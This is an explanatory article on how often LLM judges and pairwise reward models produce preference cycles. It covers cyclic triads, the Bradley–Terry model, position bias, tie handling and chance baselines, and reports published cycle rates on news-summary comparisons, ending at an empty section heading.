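# How often LLM judges and pairwise reward models violate transitivity

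## What is a preference cycle, and which models can produce one?

A preference cycle occurs when a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Statisticians have counted such cycles in human judgments since at least 1940, when Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed the count as a test of a judge's consistency. Large language models (LLMs) also produce cycles when developers ask them to compare texts two at a time and pick the better one.

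A pairwise comparator is any model that takes two items and returns the better one. Many comparators are LLM judges, which are general language models given a question, two answers and an instruction to name the better answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes both this method and single-answer grading, in which the judge scores one answer on its own. Other comparators are reward models, which developers train on records of which answers people preferred. A scalar reward model gives each answer its own score, while a pairwise reward model takes two answers together and outputs a preference between them.

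The AlpacaEval leaderboard uses the verdicts to rank chatbots by their win rate against one fixed opponent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) examines this practice. The ranker in *LLM-Blender* (2023) compares candidate answers to a prompt so that a system can return the best one. Developers also turn verdicts into training data for new models, as the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes. In *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues had LLMs decide which of two homeless households should get housing first, and which of two emergency patients a nurse should see first.

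### Transitivity and the cyclic triad

All of these uses lean on transitivity: if a comparator prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Here is an invented case in which that fails. The prompt asks for an explanation, fit for a ten-year-old, of why the sky is blue. Answer A has the physics right but reads like a textbook. Answer B is friendly and very short. Answer C is long, covers sunsets as well, and contains a mistake. Suppose the three answers rank like this:

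| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Ease of reading | B | C | A |
| Completeness | C | A | B |

Suppose a judge picks the answer in each pair that is ahead on two of the three criteria. A beats B on accuracy and completeness. B beats C on accuracy and ease of reading. C beats A on ease of reading and completeness. The three answers form a cyclic triad, and the judge would give the same three verdicts every time because its rule involves no randomness.

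A cycle like this causes different problems depending on how the verdicts are used. If a leaderboard uses B as the fixed opponent, A wins and C loses, so A ranks above C even though C beats A. A system that must return one answer to the user will pick one that another candidate beats. Training data built from the verdicts will contain three labels that no single ranking can satisfy all at once.

When a comparator judges every pair in a set once and picks one winner per pair, the verdicts form a tournament. Counting cyclic triads (cycles of three items) is enough to detect whether a tournament has any cycles, because every longer cycle contains a cyclic triad (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026, *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*). For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cyclic triad. If A beats C, then A, C and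 D do. A tournament without cyclic triads therefore has a complete ranking that agrees with every verdict.

### Two outcomes in eight

Three win-or-lose comparisons can come out in eight ways.

| A against B | B against C | C against A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | B wins | A wins | A, B, C |
| A wins | C wins | A wins | A, C, B |
| B wins | B wins | A wins | B, A, C |
| B wins | B wins | C wins | B, C, A |
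| A wins | C wins | C wins | C, A, B |
| B wins | C wins | C wins | C, B, A |
| A wins | B wins | C wins | cycle |
| B wins | C wins | A wins | cycle |

In the six transitive rows, one answer wins twice, another wins once and the third never wins. In the two cyclic rows, each answer wins exactly once, as Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995) observe in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*. A comparator that tossed a fair coin for every pair would produce each row with probability 1/8, and therefore a cycle with probability 2/8, or 25%. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* uses the same baseline, testing whether female fish order three males transitively more often than the 75% expected by chance.

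The cycle rate is the number of cyclic triads divided by the number of triples. If every verdict is a coin flip, the expected rate is one quarter, however many items there are. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya give the expected number of cyclic triads in a random tournament as twice the number of triples, multiplied by the average chance that x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. The count is doubled because a cycle can run in either direction. For coin flips that chance is ½ × ½ × ½, or one eighth, so the expected count is one quarter of the triples. The verdict between A and B is shared by every triple that contains both, but this overlap affects only how widely the count varies around its average.

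In a large tournament, 25% is also close to the highest cycle rate possible. Kendall and Babington Smith derived the maximum number of cyclic triads for a set of any size. For five items it is 5 of the 10 triples, or 50%. For 30 items it is 1,120 of 4,060, or just under 28%, and the percentage falls toward 25% as the set grows. A cycle rate of 5% is therefore more serious than it would be on a scale that ran to 100%, since it is a fifth of the rate expected from coin-flipping.

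### One number per answer, or both answers at once

A scalar reward model cannot produce a preference cycle. It scores each answer separately and prefers the one with the higher score. If A scores 2.1, B scores 1.4 and C scores 0.3, then A is above C, and no three scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. This holds for any scoring method that ends in one number. Some reward models rate several qualities separately and then take a weighted sum, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that these also assume transitivity. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a reward function can reproduce a pattern of preferences exactly when the pattern is transitive.

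The guarantee holds only if each answer keeps the same grade. An LLM that grades answers one at a time may give the same answer a 7 on one call and a 5 on the next, so requesting fresh grades for every comparison can produce a cycle. Xu and colleagues do not establish how often comparisons built from separate grades violate transitivity.

A model that reads both answers together can produce a preference cycle. The ranker in *LLM-Blender* joins the prompt and two candidates into one input and computes a score for each candidate from that input. Answer A's score can therefore change depending on whether it is paired with B or C, and nothing in the design prevents the three pairwise results from forming a cycle. The same is true of LLM judges that compare answers. For example, a judge may rate a dry answer as thorough when comparing it with B but as hard to read when comparing it with C.

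A model that reads each answer separately can still produce a cycle unless it reduces each answer to a single number. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built such a model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, representing each answer as a list of numbers. In the simplest version, each answer is an arrow on a clock face and beats any answer whose arrow is less than half a turn clockwise from its own. If three arrows are a third of a turn apart, each answer beats the next one clockwise, which makes a cycle. On deliberately cyclic preferences, this model was almost always right, while a scalar reward model, which gives each answer a single number, did about as well as guessing.

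Joint reading also takes more model calls. Scoring 16 answers with a scalar reward model takes 16 calls, but comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 if the comparator sees each pair in both orders. Developers accept the extra calls partly because comparison can reveal subtle differences between two answers, which Zheng and colleagues warn that single-answer grading may miss.

### The Bradley–Terry model

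Most work on pairwise verdicts starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item i one hidden score θᵢ and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% with a lead of 1, and about 95% with a lead of 3. Developers use this formula to train scalar reward models, adjusting the scores to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. They then train a chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. They also fit the formula to finished comparisons to produce a ranking, as Xu and colleagues do after having a judge compare every pair of 20 chatbots.

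The model's hidden scores are transitive, but they only set the probability that one item beats another. The weaker item sometimes wins, so individual verdicts can form a cycle. Three items with equal scores do so 25% of the time, the same rate as coin flipping. A cycle in a comparator's output is therefore compatible with transitive underlying scores. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) builds on the fact that, under this model, the verdict on two items with nearly equal scores should vary from one run to the next.

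### Single verdicts and settled preferences

"The judge prefers A to B" can mean that it chose A once, or that it usually chooses A. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measures the difference by repeating an identical comparison many times, and defines the flip rate as one minus the share of the most common outcome. A judge that picks A in seven runs out of ten has a flip rate of 0.3, so a single run has a 30% chance of differing from its usual verdict.

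Weak stochastic transitivity is a version of transitivity for usual preferences. *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*, a study of monkeys choosing between amounts of reward, defines it as requiring that if A beats B in more than half of the trials and B beats C in more than half, then A beats C in more than half. A comparator that follows the Bradley–Terry model always satisfies this condition, even if its single verdicts contain many cycles, because the item with the higher score always has a better than even chance of winning. The judge of the blue-sky answers violates it no matter how often anyone repeats the comparisons.

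Repeating comparisons helps distinguish accidental cycles from settled ones. In a method that grew out of decisions about treating cancer of the larynx, Maas and colleagues asked each person to compare every pair an odd number of times, and gave priority to choices that never changed. If those stable choices formed a cycle, the procedure stopped without imposing a ranking, because the researchers considered the cycle probably real.

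Averaging verdicts can hide violations of transitivity or create new ones. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found violations on individual instructions but no cycle in the average win rates of the 20 chatbots. They attribute this to the transitive verdicts far outnumbering the rest. A few cycles did appear in the averages when they showed each pair only once, in random order. Averaging over people can create a cycle that no individual has, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. If three people each hold one of the three rankings in the blue-sky example, every person is consistent, but the majority still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A reward model trained on the pooled choices of many people may therefore have a cyclic target even if each person is consistent.

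### Asking in both orders

A comparator has to receive its two answers in some order, and the order affects the verdict. A verdict that changes when the answers are swapped is called an order flip. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each question in a test set, then showed each pair to judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Most of the flips favoured whichever answer came first.

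Newer judges also flip. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles, all cut to about the same length. When the judges had to name a winner, they flipped on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model and the prompt layout. They usually favoured the summary next to the article, so the same judge could lean toward the first summary in one layout and the second in another.

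*Judging the Judges* (2026) describes position swapping, which means asking the judge twice, once with the answers in each order, as the most common defence against position bias. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and otherwise call the pair a tie. Xu and colleagues instead average the judge's preference probabilities over the two orders. Showing each pair only once, in a random order, halves the number of queries but relies on the bias cancelling out over many pairs.

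The measured cycle rate depends heavily on how a study orders the two answers in each pair. A comparator that ignores the content and always picks the first answer would have a cycle rate of zero if the experimenter always listed answers alphabetically, because A would beat B and C, and B would beat C. If the experimenter randomized the order within each pair, every verdict would be a coin flip and the expected rate would be 25%. If the experimenter asked in both orders, every pair would be a tie, leaving no wins to form a cycle. Real judges are less extreme, but the effect is visible. Zarei and colleagues kept only the triples in which all three pairs had the same winner in both orders. Between 117 and 365 of 800 triples remained, and at most 1.7% of those were cyclic. Studies that keep the unstable pairs, or that count certain patterns of ties as violations, report quite different numbers.

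Studies of pairwise comparators therefore need to measure how often they produce cycles, on which kinds of items, and what share of the cycles comes from near-tie pairs, whose items are so close in quality that the preference is close to even or unstable. That share matters most for interpreting a cycle rate, because if nearly all cycles come from near-tie pairs, a high rate may reflect the similarity of the items more than the quality of the judge. Cycles among pairs that a judge decides the same way every time would be more serious, because repeating the comparisons would not remove them.

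## How are violations counted, and why do published rates run from 1% to 68%?

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which tests a comparison model called JEV on political science studies, reports cycles in 639 of 82,160 triples, or 0.8%. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 68% non-transitivity for Qwen2.5-Max, a large model from Alibaba. The 0.8% is a share of triples, while the 68% is a share of answers, and ties can make an answer count toward the 68% even if it isn't in any cycle.

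Much of the gap between published rates arises because studies use different denominators and handle ties differently. In a small example, a judge compares five answers to one question and names a winner for every pair. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. All three beat D and E, and D beats E. Most people would say the judge contradicted itself once in these ten verdicts, but the violation rate is 10%, 40%, 60% or 100%, depending on the measure.

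### Cycles per triple

Five answers make ten triples, and only one of them (A, B and C) is cyclic. The cycle rate is therefore 10%.

Finding the cycles does not require checking every triple. The method that Kendall and Babington Smith (1940) introduced in *On the method of paired comparisons* needs only the number of wins for each answer. If there are n answers and answer i has sᵢ wins, the number of cyclic triads is

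T = C(n,3) − Σ C(sᵢ,2)

C(n,3) is the number of triples, and C(sᵢ,2) is the number of pairs among the answers that i beat. The formula works because in each transitive triple one answer beats the other two, which never happens in a cyclic triple. An answer with three wins is at the top of three triples, one for each pair of answers it beat. Adding these up over all answers gives the number of transitive triples, and the rest are cyclic. In the example, A, B and C have three wins each, D has one and E has none. That makes 3 + 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 9 transitive triples out of 10, so T = 1.

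The largest possible T is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. The coefficient of consistency, written ζ (zeta), compares the actual count with this maximum:

ζ = 1 − T / T_max

Five answers can form at most 5 three-way cycles, so a single cycle gives ζ = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. ζ is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible.

The cycle rate r and ζ can each be calculated from the other if n, the number of answers, is known. Pokharel and colleagues use the formula ζ = 1 − r × f(n), where f(n) is 4(n − 2)/(n + 1) for odd n and 4(n − 1)/(n + 2) for even n. This factor is 2 for five answers and about 3.6 for thirty, and it approaches 4 as n grows. A cycle rate of 10% therefore gives a ζ of 0.80 with five answers, 0.64 with thirty, and close to 0.60 with several hundred. Two judges with the same ζ may have different cycle rates if they ranked sets of different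 sizes. For JEV, which compared every pair of 80 responses, a cycle rate of 0.8% corresponds to a ζ of 0.97.

Both measures also depend on which items are in the set. Without D and E, the judge in the example would have a cycle rate of 100% and a ζ of 0. Including these two weak answers adds nine easy triples and no new cycles. Pokharel and colleagues prove a general version of this for a Bradley–Terry judge whose items are equally spaced in quality. As the number of items n increases, the expected number of cycles grows in proportion to n and the number of triples in proportion to n³, so the cycle rate falls roughly as 1/n². A study that includes many plainly bad answers therefore tends to report a lower rate than one that tests the same judge on good answers only.

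When comparing every pair is impractical, researchers can estimate the cycle rate from a sample. Pokharel and colleagues had their judges compare 40% of the pairs in their largest sets. A triple is usable only if all three of its pairs are in the sample, which leaves 0.4³, or 6.4%, of triples. If the pairs are picked at random, the cycle rate among these triples is an unbiased estimate of the rate for the full set. If pairs are picked by their verdicts, the estimate may be biased. For example, the low rate that Zarei and colleagues found among order-stable triples is not an estimate of the rate among other triples.

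### Cycles per document, per subset and per answer

The other counting measures start from the same verdicts and use larger units. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four LLM judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles. They report the cycle rate, and also the share of articles with at least one cycle:

share of documents = documents with T ≥ 1 / all documents

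The five-answer example has one document, which contains a cycle, so the share of documents with a cycle is 100%. In Gupta and Kumar's data, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic, but 33% to 67% of articles had at least one cycle. Each article's eight summaries make 56 triples, and a single cyclic triple is enough for the whole article to count. When Llama-3.1-70B judged the coherence of the summaries, about 13 of the 1,680 triples were cyclic, and they were spread across ten of the 30 articles.

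The cycle rate and the document share don't determine each other. The eight summaries of an article can contain up to 20 cycles, so a cycle rate of 1.2% could mean 20 cycles in one article, for a share of 3%, or one cycle in each of twenty articles, for a share of 67%. Gupta and Kumar argue for reporting the document share because a low average can hide a few articles on which the judge is very inconsistent. In their worst case, 30% of the triples for one article were cyclic. The share wouldn't reveal such an article either, because an article with one cycle counts the same as an article with seventeen. To find it, readers would need the rates for individual articles, which Gupta and Kumar also recommend publishing.

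Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, divide by subsets of answers. Their non-transitivity ratio is

NTR_k = V_k / C(n,k)

where V_k is the number of subsets of k answers that contain at least one violation. With k = 3 the subsets are triples. With k = 4 the five-answer example has five subsets, one for each answer left out. Those that leave out D or E still contain A, B and C, so 2 of 5, or 40%, count as violations. With k = 5 there is only one subset and the ratio is 100%.

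A set of four answers contains four triples, so moving from k = 3 to k = 4 can multiply the rate by as much as four, as it does in the example. The increase is smaller when several violations fall in the same subset. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues measured three judges both ways, and the ratio rose from 17–20% for triples to 43–49% for sets of four. Their main results use sets of four and five because they found that triples gave too few violations to tell judges apart. Reading one of those percentages as a cycle rate makes the judge seem far worse than it is.

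Yu and colleagues count answers. They draw the verdicts as a network, with an arrow from the loser of each pair to the winner. A strongly connected component is a group of answers in which the arrows lead from any member to any other and back again. Their measure is

ρ = answers in non-transitive components / all answers

with both numbers summed over all questions. A component has to contain at least three answers to count. In the five-answer example the arrows run in a circle through A, B and C, and no arrow leads from those three back down to D or E. Three of five answers are in the component, so ρ is 60%.

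A long cycle can put many answers in one component even if few triples are cyclic. Suppose the judge had ranked the five answers consistently from A to E, except that it picked E over A. Only the three triples that contain both A and E would be cyclic, a rate of 30%. But all five answers would be in one component, because A would beat B, B would beat C, C would beat D, D would beat E, and E would beat A, so that one verdict would raise ρ from 0 to 100%.

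### Degrees of violation

All the counts above treat a blatant contradiction and a narrow one alike. Xu and colleagues give the example of a judge that is certain A beats B and B beats C. The judge violates transitivity whether it gives A a 49% chance of beating C or no chance at all. Xu and colleagues therefore supplement their count with a soft non-transitivity deviation (SNTD), which uses the judge's probabilities.

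The calculation predicts each verdict from the other two, using the Bradley–Terry model. If p_AB is the probability that the judge picks A over B, the implied difference in score is

s_AB = ln( p_AB / (1 − p_AB) )

Score differences add up, so the gap between A and B should equal the gap between A and C minus the gap between B and C. The predicted probability is

p̂_AB = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_AC − s_BC))

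(Xu and colleagues print the exponent with the opposite sign, which conflicts with their own definition of the score gap.) SNTD is the average distance between the observed and predicted probabilities over the three pairs:

SNTD = ⅓ × [ JSD(p_AB, p̂_AB) + JSD(p_BC, p̂_BC) + JSD(p_AC, p̂_AC) ]

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, reaches 1 when they do not overlap at all. Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with average win rates. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. From these rates, GPT-4-Turbo should have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. This departs slightly from the prediction but does not form a cycle.

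SNTD requires probabilities, so suppose the judge in the five-answer example gives every winner a 90% chance. In the cyclic triad, the other two verdicts imply that A has about a 1% chance of beating B, but the judge gives it 90%. That triad has an SNTD of 0.71. The nine transitive triples also score above zero. If A has a 90% chance of beating D, and D has a 90% chance of beating E, then A should have about a 99% chance of beating E under the Bradley–Terry model, but the judge gives it 90%. Each of these triples has an SNTD of 0.11, and the average over all ten is 0.17.

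SNTD therefore measures how far a judge departs from the Bradley–Terry model, which is a stricter standard than transitivity. A judge that never produces a cycle can still have a positive SNTD if it is about equally confident in easy and hard comparisons. A judge that gives 50% to every pair is useless but has an SNTD of zero.

JEV's violation rate on the same texts is also either 1.6% or 19.8%, depending on the standard. *JEV versus LLMs* found that weak stochastic transitivity held in 98.4% of the triples it examined. This standard requires only that if A is more likely than not to beat B, and B to beat C, then A is more likely than not to beat C. Strong stochastic transitivity, which held in 80.2%, requires A's chance of beating C to be at least as high as both A's chance of beating B and B's chance of beating C. The paper concludes that JEV is more reliable about the direction of a difference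 than about its size.

A study can also test for a ranking without counting violations. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether an LLM's repeated choices among seven moral principles fit a single order. The model chooses which of two moral violations is worse. An order fits if, for every pair, the model picks the higher-ranked principle with probability at least λ. With λ = ½, the model must follow the order at least half the time, which in practice is the same requirement as weak stochastic transitivity. With λ = 9/10, it must follow the order at least nine times out of ten. If the judge in the five-answer example kept giving the same verdicts, no order would fit even at ½, because any order of A, B and C contradicts at least one verdict. At 9/10, a judge could fail without any cycle in its usual preferences, for example by picking A over B only 80% of the time.

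### What ties do

Every pair in the original five-answer example has a winner, but many studies of LLM judges allow ties, and they create them in different ways. Xu and colleagues average the judge's probabilities over the two answer orders and count any average from 0.475 to 0.525 as a tie. Wang and colleagues let the judge declare a tie, and they also record a tie when the verdict flips after the answers are swapped. Yu and colleagues also treat these flips as ties, and draw them as arrows in both directions.

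With ties allowed, each comparison has three possible results, so three comparisons have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. In 13 of these the answers can be ranked, with tied answers sharing a place. The other 14 are violations, and Xu and colleagues count all of them in their percentage of non-transitive cases (PNT):

PNT = instructions with a violation / all instructions

Each instruction here contributes one triple of answers, one from each of three chosen chatbots. For triples, the same 14 outcomes are violations under the definition from Wang and colleagues.

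| Ties among the three pairs | Possible outcomes | Violations | What a violation looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
| One | 12 | 6 | A beats B, B beats C, A ties with C |
| Two | 6 | 6 | A ties with B, B ties with C, A beats C |
| Three | 1 | 0 | (all three are equal) |

Only two of the 14 violations are cycles. The other 12 are tie-based, meaning they break transitivity only because at least one verdict is a tie. A triple with exactly two ties is always a violation.

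Xu and colleagues report their results both with and without the tie band, so the effect of the band on a fixed set of verdicts is visible. Without it, exact ties are so rare that the percentage is almost purely a cycle rate. These are the figures for three chatbots of similar quality:

| Judge | Without the tie band | With the tie band |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 2.86% | 8.45% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.99% | 20.87% |

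With the band, the number of instructions with a violation rises from 23 to 68 for GPT-4-Turbo, and the percentage becomes ten times as large for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo appears slightly more transitive than GPT-4-Turbo without the band but much less transitive with it. SNTD uses the probabilities directly, so the band does not affect it. GPT-3.5-Turbo is clearly worse on that measure, at 0.26 against 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo.

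The band affects GPT-3.5-Turbo so strongly because of the model's position bias. The model tends to favour one position with high confidence, so its verdicts on the two orderings of a pair largely cancel and average close to 0.5. With the band, many pairs become ties, and ties mixed with a few wins produce violations. Without the band, the small remainder decides each pair. Xu and colleagues suspect that this remainder reflects other fixed biases, such as a bias towards longer answers. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly transitive, so a low cycle rate here may be little evidence that the judge can recognise quality.

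The band can also turn consistent preferences into a violation. If a judge gives A 53% against B, B 53% against C, and A 52% against C, all three results fit the order A, B, C. But a band that includes 52% and not 53% makes the last comparison a tie, so the triple counts as a violation.

Ties can affect the component measure even more. Suppose A beats B, and both tie with C. There is no strict cycle, but each tie is a two-way arrow, so a path runs from A to C to B and back to A, which puts all three answers in one component. Yu and colleagues leave out components in which every pair is a tie, but this one counts because it contains a win.

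The five-answer example can be changed to match. Let A beat B, let both tie with C, and leave everything else as it was.

| Measure | A, B and C form a cycle | A beats B, both tie with C |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic triads among all triples | 10% | 0% |
| Violating triples, ties included | 10% | 10% |
| Violating sets of four answers | 40% | 40% |
| Answers in non-transitive components | 60% | 60% |
| Documents with a cyclic triad | 100% | 0% |

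The measures from Wang and colleagues and from Yu and colleagues give identical results for the two judges. Only a count of strict cycles distinguishes the judges. The original form of ζ assumes a winner for every pair, so it does not apply to the second judge. It would apply if that judge were forced to choose. If the judge then settled both ties by tossing a coin, a cycle would appear one time in four.

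### When a tie-based violation is reasonable

Someone may prefer coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five, yet be unable to taste a difference of a hundredth of a cube. In a row of 401 cups that runs from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, the drinker is indifferent between neighbouring cups but clearly prefers the first to the last. This violates transitivity under the 14-outcome definition, though the preferences are not irrational.

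Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, built a theory of preference around this limit. He objected that standard utility theory, by treating indifference as transitive, requires people to discriminate perfectly between utilities. Jamison and Lau (1973), in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, made the same point about weak orders, which are rankings that allow ties. The 13 acceptable outcomes for a triple are exactly the weak orders of three answers, so PNT also requires perfect discrimination from a judge.

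In a semiorder, each item has a score, and the judge prefers the higher-scoring of two items only if its lead exceeds a fixed threshold. Otherwise, the judge calls a tie. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and answers A, B and C score 7.0, 6.7 and 6.4. A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C because its lead is 0.6. This triple counts as a violation even though the judge's scores are consistent and it applies the same rule to every pair.

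A threshold cannot explain every violation. If A is more than 0.5 ahead of B, and B is more than 0.5 ahead of C, then A is more than 1.0 ahead of C and must win. So a judge with this threshold will never produce a strict cycle, or a tie between A and C when A beats B and B beats C. Of the 14 violations, the six with two ties fit a semiorder, and the other eight do not.

Wang and colleagues divide their violations the same way. Their "inequality inconsistency" is the group of six, and their "circular inconsistency" is the other eight, which include chains of wins that end in a tie as well as true cycles. Most of the violations they found were of the inequality type, so a large part of their headline rates could come from judges that have consistent scores but limited ability to tell responses apart.

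Position bias can produce the same pattern. A judge might score each answer consistently but add 0.5 to whichever comes first. If A leads B by more than 0.5, A wins in both orders. If the lead is smaller, the verdict changes with the order, and both Wang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues would record a tie. The result is a semiorder with a threshold of 0.5. The bias is a real fault that the measures should detect, but the judge's preferences contain no cycles. Debiasing the judge would remove these violations, but it would not help a judge whose criteria conflict, like the one comparing the blue-sky answers.

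Yu and colleagues discuss judges' limited ability to tell answers apart, using the idea of a just noticeable difference from the psychology of perception. They suggest that many comparisons below this limit can add up to a cycle. But a threshold alone would produce only ties. For a strict cycle, the judge must also pick winners at random or on changing grounds when it cannot tell two answers apart. This happens when a prompt demands a choice between two nearly equal answers, so a forced-choice study may record cycles where a study that allows ties records tie-based violations.

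### What a coin-flipping judge would score

A percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what a judge with no preferences would score. That chance level is 25% for the cycle rate, but for other measures it usually depends on the number of answers and how the study handles ties.

If every verdict were a coin flip, the share of documents containing a cycle would depend on the number of answers compared. With n answers there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible sets of verdicts, and only n! of them are free of cycles, one for each possible ranking. For five answers that is 120 out of 1,024, so 88% of documents would contain a cycle. For the eight summaries in Gupta and Kumar's study, the figure is more than 99.9%. Their 33% to 67% is therefore well below chance, though it would look alarming next to 25%, the chance level for a single set of three answers.

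If the judge flips a coin separately for each order of the two answers, half of all pairs become ties, and violations appear in 59% of triples and 94% of sets of four. Yu and colleagues tested judges on seven answers per question, where more than 99.9% of answers would fall in a non-transitive component by chance. Qwen2.5-Max's 68% is well below this, just as JEV's 0.8% is well below 25%. The two models still can't be compared by their distance from chance, because the same mistake affects the two measures differently.

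In the table below, "coin flip in each order" means that the judge decides at random each time it sees a pair, and that the study records a tie when the two verdicts disagree.

| Measure | Denominator | Treatment of ties | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle rate | All triples | None allowed | 25% |
| Coefficient of consistency (ζ) | Largest possible number of cyclic triads | None allowed | 0.50 for 5 answers, 0.09 for 30 (1 is perfect) |
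| Share of documents with a cycle | All documents | None allowed | 88% for 5 answers, over 99.9% for 8 |
| Percentage of non-transitive cases (PNT) | All instructions, with one triple each | Averages from 0.475 to 0.525 are ties; tie-based violations count | 25% without ties; 52% if win, loss and tie are equally likely |
| Soft deviation (SNTD) | Average over the three pairs of a triple | Uses probabilities, so no ties | No fixed level; 0 if every probability is 50% |
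| Non-transitivity ratio (NTR_k) | All subsets of k answers | Declared ties and order flips are ties; tie-based violations count | Coin flip in each order: 59% for k = 3, 94% for k = 4 |
| Share of answers in non-transitive components (ρ) | All answers | Order flips link answers in both directions | Coin flip in each order: over 99.9% for 7 answers |

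## How often do cycles appear when LLM judges compare written answers?

When LLM judges compare news summaries and must pick a winner every time, about 1% to 4% of triples form cycles, compared with the 25% expected if they picked at random. Published rates for long answers and chat answers are higher, from 4.7% to 44%. Much of that difference comes from which triples the researchers excluded and how they handled verdicts that changed when the order of the answers was swapped.

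### News summaries

SummEval is a collection of 100 news articles, each with summaries by 16 automatic systems and scores from human annotators. Gupta and Kumar took their 30 articles, with eight summaries each, from it. Their judges compared the summaries on one criterion at a time and had to answer "A" or "B". The criteria were coherence (whether the summary's sentences fit together), relevance (whether it picks out the important content), fluency (whether the sentences read well) and consistency (whether its facts match the article).

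Each cell below covers 1,680 triples. The first figure is the cycle rate, and the figure in brackets is the share of articles with at least one cycle.

| Judge | Coherence | Relevance | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% (33%) | 1.1% (37%) | 3.3% (67%) | 1.2% (37%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% (47%) | 2.0% (53%) | 2.6% (53%) | 1.3% (43%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% (50%) | 2.3% (50%) | 2.4% (60%) | 2.5% (57%) |
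| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% (50%) | 2.9% (53%) | 3.4% (53%) | 3.6% (63%) |

The 16 cycle rates average 2.3%, less than a tenth of the coin-flip rate.

In Gupta and Kumar's study, cycle rates vary more between judges than between criteria. Averaged over the four criteria, they range from 1.6% for Llama to 3.5% for Mistral. Averaged over the four judges, they range from 2.1% for relevance to 2.9% for fluency. Gupta and Kumar nevertheless conclude that the criterion matters more than the judge, based mainly on a separate test. In that test, the judges scored summaries from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated the range of human scores compatible with each judge's score. The ranges were much wider for fluency and consistency than for relevance.

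Fluency has the highest average cycle rate. Gupta and Kumar plausibly suggest that this is because nearly all the summaries in SummEval are fluent, so a judge has little basis for choosing between them. But this result depends heavily on Llama, whose rate for fluency is four times its rate for coherence. Without Llama, the gap between the fluency and coherence averages shrinks from 0.8 percentage points to 0.2. Mistral produced more cycles on coherence than on fluency.

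Mistral's coherence verdicts also include the worst single article in the study, with 17 cyclic triples out of 56 (30.4%). The maximum is 20, so the coefficient of consistency for this article is 1 − 17/20, or 0.15. A judge flipping coins would produce 14 cyclic triples on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so 17 is an unremarkable result for random choice and is no evidence that Mistral was following a ranking on this article.

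That one article accounted for about a quarter of Mistral's cycles on coherence. Across the other 29 articles, Mistral's cycle rate was about 3.2%, still the highest of the four judges. Qwen had at most eight cycles on any one article, GPT-4o-mini at most four, and Llama at most two.

How the study ordered the answers may have kept all these rates down. Gupta and Kumar made 40,320 calls, exactly three per pair for each judge and criterion. Three calls always give one summary a majority, but they can't be split equally between the two orders. If the same system's summary always came first, position bias would have made the verdicts more transitive.

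Zarei and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only order-stable triples. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 as judges, each with two prompt layouts, and found 13 cycles in 2,032 stable triples (0.6%). Four of the eight combinations of judge and layout had no cycles. GPT-OSS-120b with the article placed before the summaries had the most, with six cycles in 352 stable triples.

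A judge that flipped a coin on every call would produce cycles in 25% of the triples that passed this filter, so the observed 0.6% is strong evidence that the stable verdicts follow a ranking. The individual rates are less precise. DeepSeek had no cycles with the article first, but only 117 of its 800 triples were stable, and Zarei and colleagues note that this is compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%.

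### Student essays and school texts

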